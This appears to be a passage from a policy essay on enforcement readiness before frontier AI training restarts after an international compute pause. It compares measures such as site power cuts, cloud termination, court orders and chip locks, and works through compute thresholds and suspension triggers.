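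Larger exercises are still necessary to show whether the steps work together. The Asia-Pacific members of the Proliferation Security Initiative have held one every year since 2014 except 2020, so an annual live drill seems realistic. Treaty members could also hold discussion exercises twice a year and after any change of government in a leading member. They also need to revise the pass marks regularly. If algorithms improve threefold in a year and members lower the ceiling to match, a training run that took 69 hours to reach the ceiling would take only 23. A pass from two years earlier would then be poor evidence for letting frontier training restart.

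Exercises are useful only if someone fixes the faults they reveal. In 2019 the US health department led an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge, and much of that confusion returned when Covid arrived a few months later. Each fault needs a named official to fix it and a date for testing that step again.

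## Decide what must exist before training restarts

If a pause ends in stages, governments will raise the compute limit while millions of AI chips are still in use. They will then need enforcement readiness, which means the legal authority, equipment, staff and practice to stop a violation in the time available. Published plans for ending a pause rarely mention enforcement readiness.

### What published plans require

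*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would keep its restrictions until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build and deploy very powerful AI safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a ban on the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". It is unclear whether "control mechanisms" would include a way to stop violators.

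Two of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest, controls on misuse and a monitored joint project, would help with enforcement, but none of the conditions requires anyone to show that they could stop a prohibited run. The draft may omit this requirement because it sets up its enforcement system when the halt begins, long before anyone considers lifting it. Even so, the staged plan has the United States and China test methods for checking chip use before the ban takes effect, but includes no similar test of the response to a violation.

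Finke compares seven approaches to relaxing a compute limit, such as a fixed end date, progress in safety research or an absence of AI-related incidents. None concerns the ability to stop a violator. Finke assumes that the signatories cannot halt each other's training, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. Finke recommends giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions. If governments still disagreed by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they ended it, training would restart with no limit to enforce.

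Finke judges conditions partly by how accurately they track the danger and how easily governments can verify them. Enforcement readiness is easy to verify, because a drill shows whether inspectors can stop the chips in time. But it tracks the danger poorly, since a government that can stop a run quickly may still not know whether the next model is safe. It should therefore supplement conditions about safety, not replace them.

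Some proposals from 2026 come closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, treat a full pause as a stopgap until measures are in place that allow training to resume. In one version of their next stage, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to run models for customers and 25% for safety work that they publish, and outside auditors would check this. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit milder than switching chips off depends on such audits. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, similarly expects that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. Audits can only reveal a violation, though, and someone still has to end it.

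Two other proposals include a way to stop a violator. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei now suggests a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and wants the government to be able to block training. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040 under "mutually assured compute destruction", where each side could destroy the other's computing power. Beyond this threat and open research, countries would have to handle problems case by case, according to a reply in *ai 2040 is it actually a deal* that defends the plan.

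None of these proposals requires a tested ability to stop violators before training restarts, though the tools themselves are common. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and four include kill switches.

### How the measures compare

The table combines the evidence on each measure. Most of the build times are rough estimates, and they assume that governments want to act.

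| Measure | Time to stop a run | Whom it reaches | Reversible? | Harm to others | Time to build | Exists today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut at a monitored site | Minutes to hours | Firms, and states that still admit inspectors | Yes | Outages for other users of the site | About a year | The methods do, but no treaty inspectors |
| Cloud termination | Minutes | Anyone renting chips | Yes | Mistakes about customers | Months | Yes, at individual providers |
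| Emergency court order | About a day | Domestic firms | Yes | Small if officials compensate mistakes | One to two years, for a new law | The orders do, but no training limit |
| Supply cutoff | Too slow for installed chips | States that import chips | Mostly | Lost trade, retaliation | Months | Yes, mainly American |
| Customs seizure | Only delays a cluster | Covert buyers | Until forfeiture | Delays to lawful cargo | One to two years | Partly |
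| Sanctions | Months to years | States that depend on trade | Yes | Civilians and trading partners | Up to a year | Yes, but none tied to compute |
| Fines and prison | Years | Firms and their staff | Fines only | Small | One to two years | No training offence |
| Locks on chips | Hours to weeks | Anyone whose chips have them | Yes, if temporary | Large if the system fails | 5.5 to 8 years | Only parts |
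| Sabotage or attack | Hours, after long preparation | Mainly small states | No | Possibly war | Years, for sabotage | In a few countries |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud access controls, export controls and physical inspections are deployable now. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035.

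*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proactive enforcement, such as a chip that refuses to exceed its allowance, from reactive enforcement, such as seizing chips after a violation. Proactive tools would be the most useful, since they would make response time much less important, but they would also take the longest to build, and the paper acknowledges that the hardware is not ready. If training restarts in the next few years, enforcement would therefore have to rely mostly on reacting quickly.

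Even these times may be optimistic. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the *AI 2040* plan's scenario reaches worldwide enforcement in about three years, although by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

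### A minimum set for each violator

Four things should work on the day training restarts: authority to decide, fast shutdown at monitored sites, emergency court orders and cloud termination. Great powers need a fifth measure because nobody can force them to accept these four.

| Violator | Must work on the first day | Can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | A licence that officials can suspend at once, a judge on call, breakers that inspectors can reach, and cloud providers ready to end a job and lock its storage | Locks on new chips |
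| Small state | A voting rule that the accused cannot block, supply and sanctions orders already signed, and large permitted runs only in data centres abroad | New rules on chip supply, wider transit controls, locks |
| Great power | Resident inspectors, a direct line that senior officials answer, and slow links between most of its chips | Locks that rival governments design together and control jointly |

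The first row is the easiest to justify because every tool in it either exists or needs only a law and some staff. If a government cannot stop one of its own companies during a drill, it should not let that company train a larger model. The law may take the longest. Leicht and Singer thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time on pacing, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

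Every large cloud provider in the member countries has to cut off a violator's access because, as Ansari warns, a customer who loses access can move to a less regulated country.

For small states, the location of the chips matters more than the penalties. If a small state trains in another member's data centre, the operator can end the run within minutes. If it trains at home and expels the inspectors, the coalition has to rely on sanctions and supply cutoffs.

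No set of tools would let outsiders stop a great power. The first-day requirements for the United States and China are therefore meant to lengthen the warning and make it unmistakable. Slow links would force a government to rewire its data centres before a very large run, and if it expelled inspectors, everyone else would know that something was wrong. Whether that is enough is a political judgement that governments should make openly before they agree to a restart.

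New supply rules can wait because existing export controls already work to some extent, and no supply rule stops a training run on chips that are already installed. Locks can also wait, because requiring them first would extend the pause by at least five years. But work on them should start during the pause because, as Ansari points out, locks depend on chipmaking being concentrated, and that may not last much longer than the locks take to develop. One way to keep governments from postponing locks forever would be to forbid any increase beyond 10^25 FLOP until the largest clusters have them.

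### A restart at 10^25 FLOP

Suppose members of the draft agreement raise its limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for approved runs at declared sites and cap each run at 10,000 H100-equivalents. An approved run then takes 29 days.

A company that simply kept training past its limit would add about 3.5% of the permitted total each day. If inspectors read the meters daily and officials needed three days to stop the run, it would end at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first-day tools pass this test comfortably.

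A small state with the same cluster on its own territory is a harder case. If it expelled the inspectors on day 20 and kept training, it would reach 10^26 FLOP 269 days later. Sanctions would probably be too slow, so the coalition might have to choose between accepting the run and using force. The minimum set therefore keeps such runs in data centres abroad.

A great power with a million H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 days. If slow links forced it to spend a month rewiring first, its rivals would have about 33 days to negotiate, publish evidence or prepare their own response, but they probably couldn't stop the run.

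Permitted training also shortens the time left to respond, and the effect grows as algorithms improve. The next table shows how long a run would take to become dangerous after passing the legal limit, assuming that 10^26 FLOP would produce a dangerous model today and that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the restart | 100,000 H100s, limit of 10^24 | 100,000 H100s, limit of 10^25 | 10,000 H100s, limit of 10^25 |
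|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 days | 26 days | 260 days |
| 1 | 9.4 days | 6.8 days | 68 days |
| 2 | 2.9 days | 7.7 hours | 3.2 days |

At first, the higher limit reduces the time officials have to respond by only three days. Two years later, it leaves them less than a working day to stop a cluster of 100,000 chips, far too little time for the 54-hour response in the sample exercise. Capping clusters at 10,000 chips would still give them just over three days. Soon after that, even a legal run would be dangerous. Permission to train at 10^25 FLOP should therefore expire after a year unless members renew it, and members should lower the limit if algorithms have improved.

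The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets its technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. Those tests could also trigger a suspension, along with several other events:

- If the meters at a site stop reporting for more than 24 hours, its run stops.
- If a run exceeds its approved total by more than 5%, all of that company's runs stop.
- If a copy of a permitted model leaves a site without approval, the company's runs stop until investigators find out where it went.
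- If a country keeps inspectors out for more than 24 hours, it loses permission for all its runs, and other members start the measures they have prepared.
- If a permitted model can do what governments expected only from a run of 10^26 FLOP, every permitted run stops.
- If members fail the same live drill twice, every permitted run stops until they pass.

Only the last two events suspend everyone's training, because they mean that the limit or the response no longer works. If one company's violation stopped all permitted training, a rival or an opponent of the restart could provoke a violation. Finke raises a similar worry about making a restart depend on an absence of AI incidents, which someone could stage. If the United States or China openly violated the limit, halting everyone else's permitted runs wouldn't stop the violator, so the other members should decide what to do at the time.

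### Objections

A long list of conditions could make a pause permanent. If governments have a 90% chance of meeting each condition on time, and the chances are independent, they have a 59% chance of meeting all the conditions on a list of five but only a 21% chance on a list of fifteen. A government that prefers the pause could also fail its own drills deliberately. These are good reasons to keep the first-day list short, publish the pass marks when the pause begins, and have outsiders run the drills. A country that fails to meet its domestic conditions could lose permission to train at its own sites without delaying the others. This doesn't help if the country is the United States or China, since each would probably refuse to wait while the other trained.

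Enforcement may matter more during a pause than after it, because rivals have stopped improving their models and a successful cheat could gain a large lead. Governments should therefore have whatever tools they can get when the pause begins. The condition still belongs at the restart, because a pause that switches off the largest clusters is easier to enforce. A power meter will show whether they are running, whereas after a partial restart, a legal run and an illegal one look the same until total compute passes the limit. It would be a mistake to delay a pause until the tools for ending it are ready. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could today require its companies to slow down with almost no further preparation.

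Enforcement capacity decays when it isn't used, as trained staff leave and equipment ages. A restart can help, because permitted runs give inspectors regular work. Officials could order a one-hour stop at an unannounced time during every approved run. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping 10,000 chips would cost $20,000, and the run could continue from its last checkpoint. This would test the real breakers and staff, though only at sites whose operators cooperate.

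The hardest objection to answer is that states may refuse to build tools that others could use against them. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative for this reason. The first-day list avoids part of the problem because governments keep control of their own courts and police, and inspectors at a power plant or data centre are less threatening than a foreign-controlled off switch in every chip.

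If the United States or China refuses even resident inspectors, this kind of restart is impossible, but training might resume anyway. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for an immediate pause on AI research and development and a serious attempt at a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. That might still be safer than racing at full speed, but the pace would depend on China's progress rather than on an enforceable limit.
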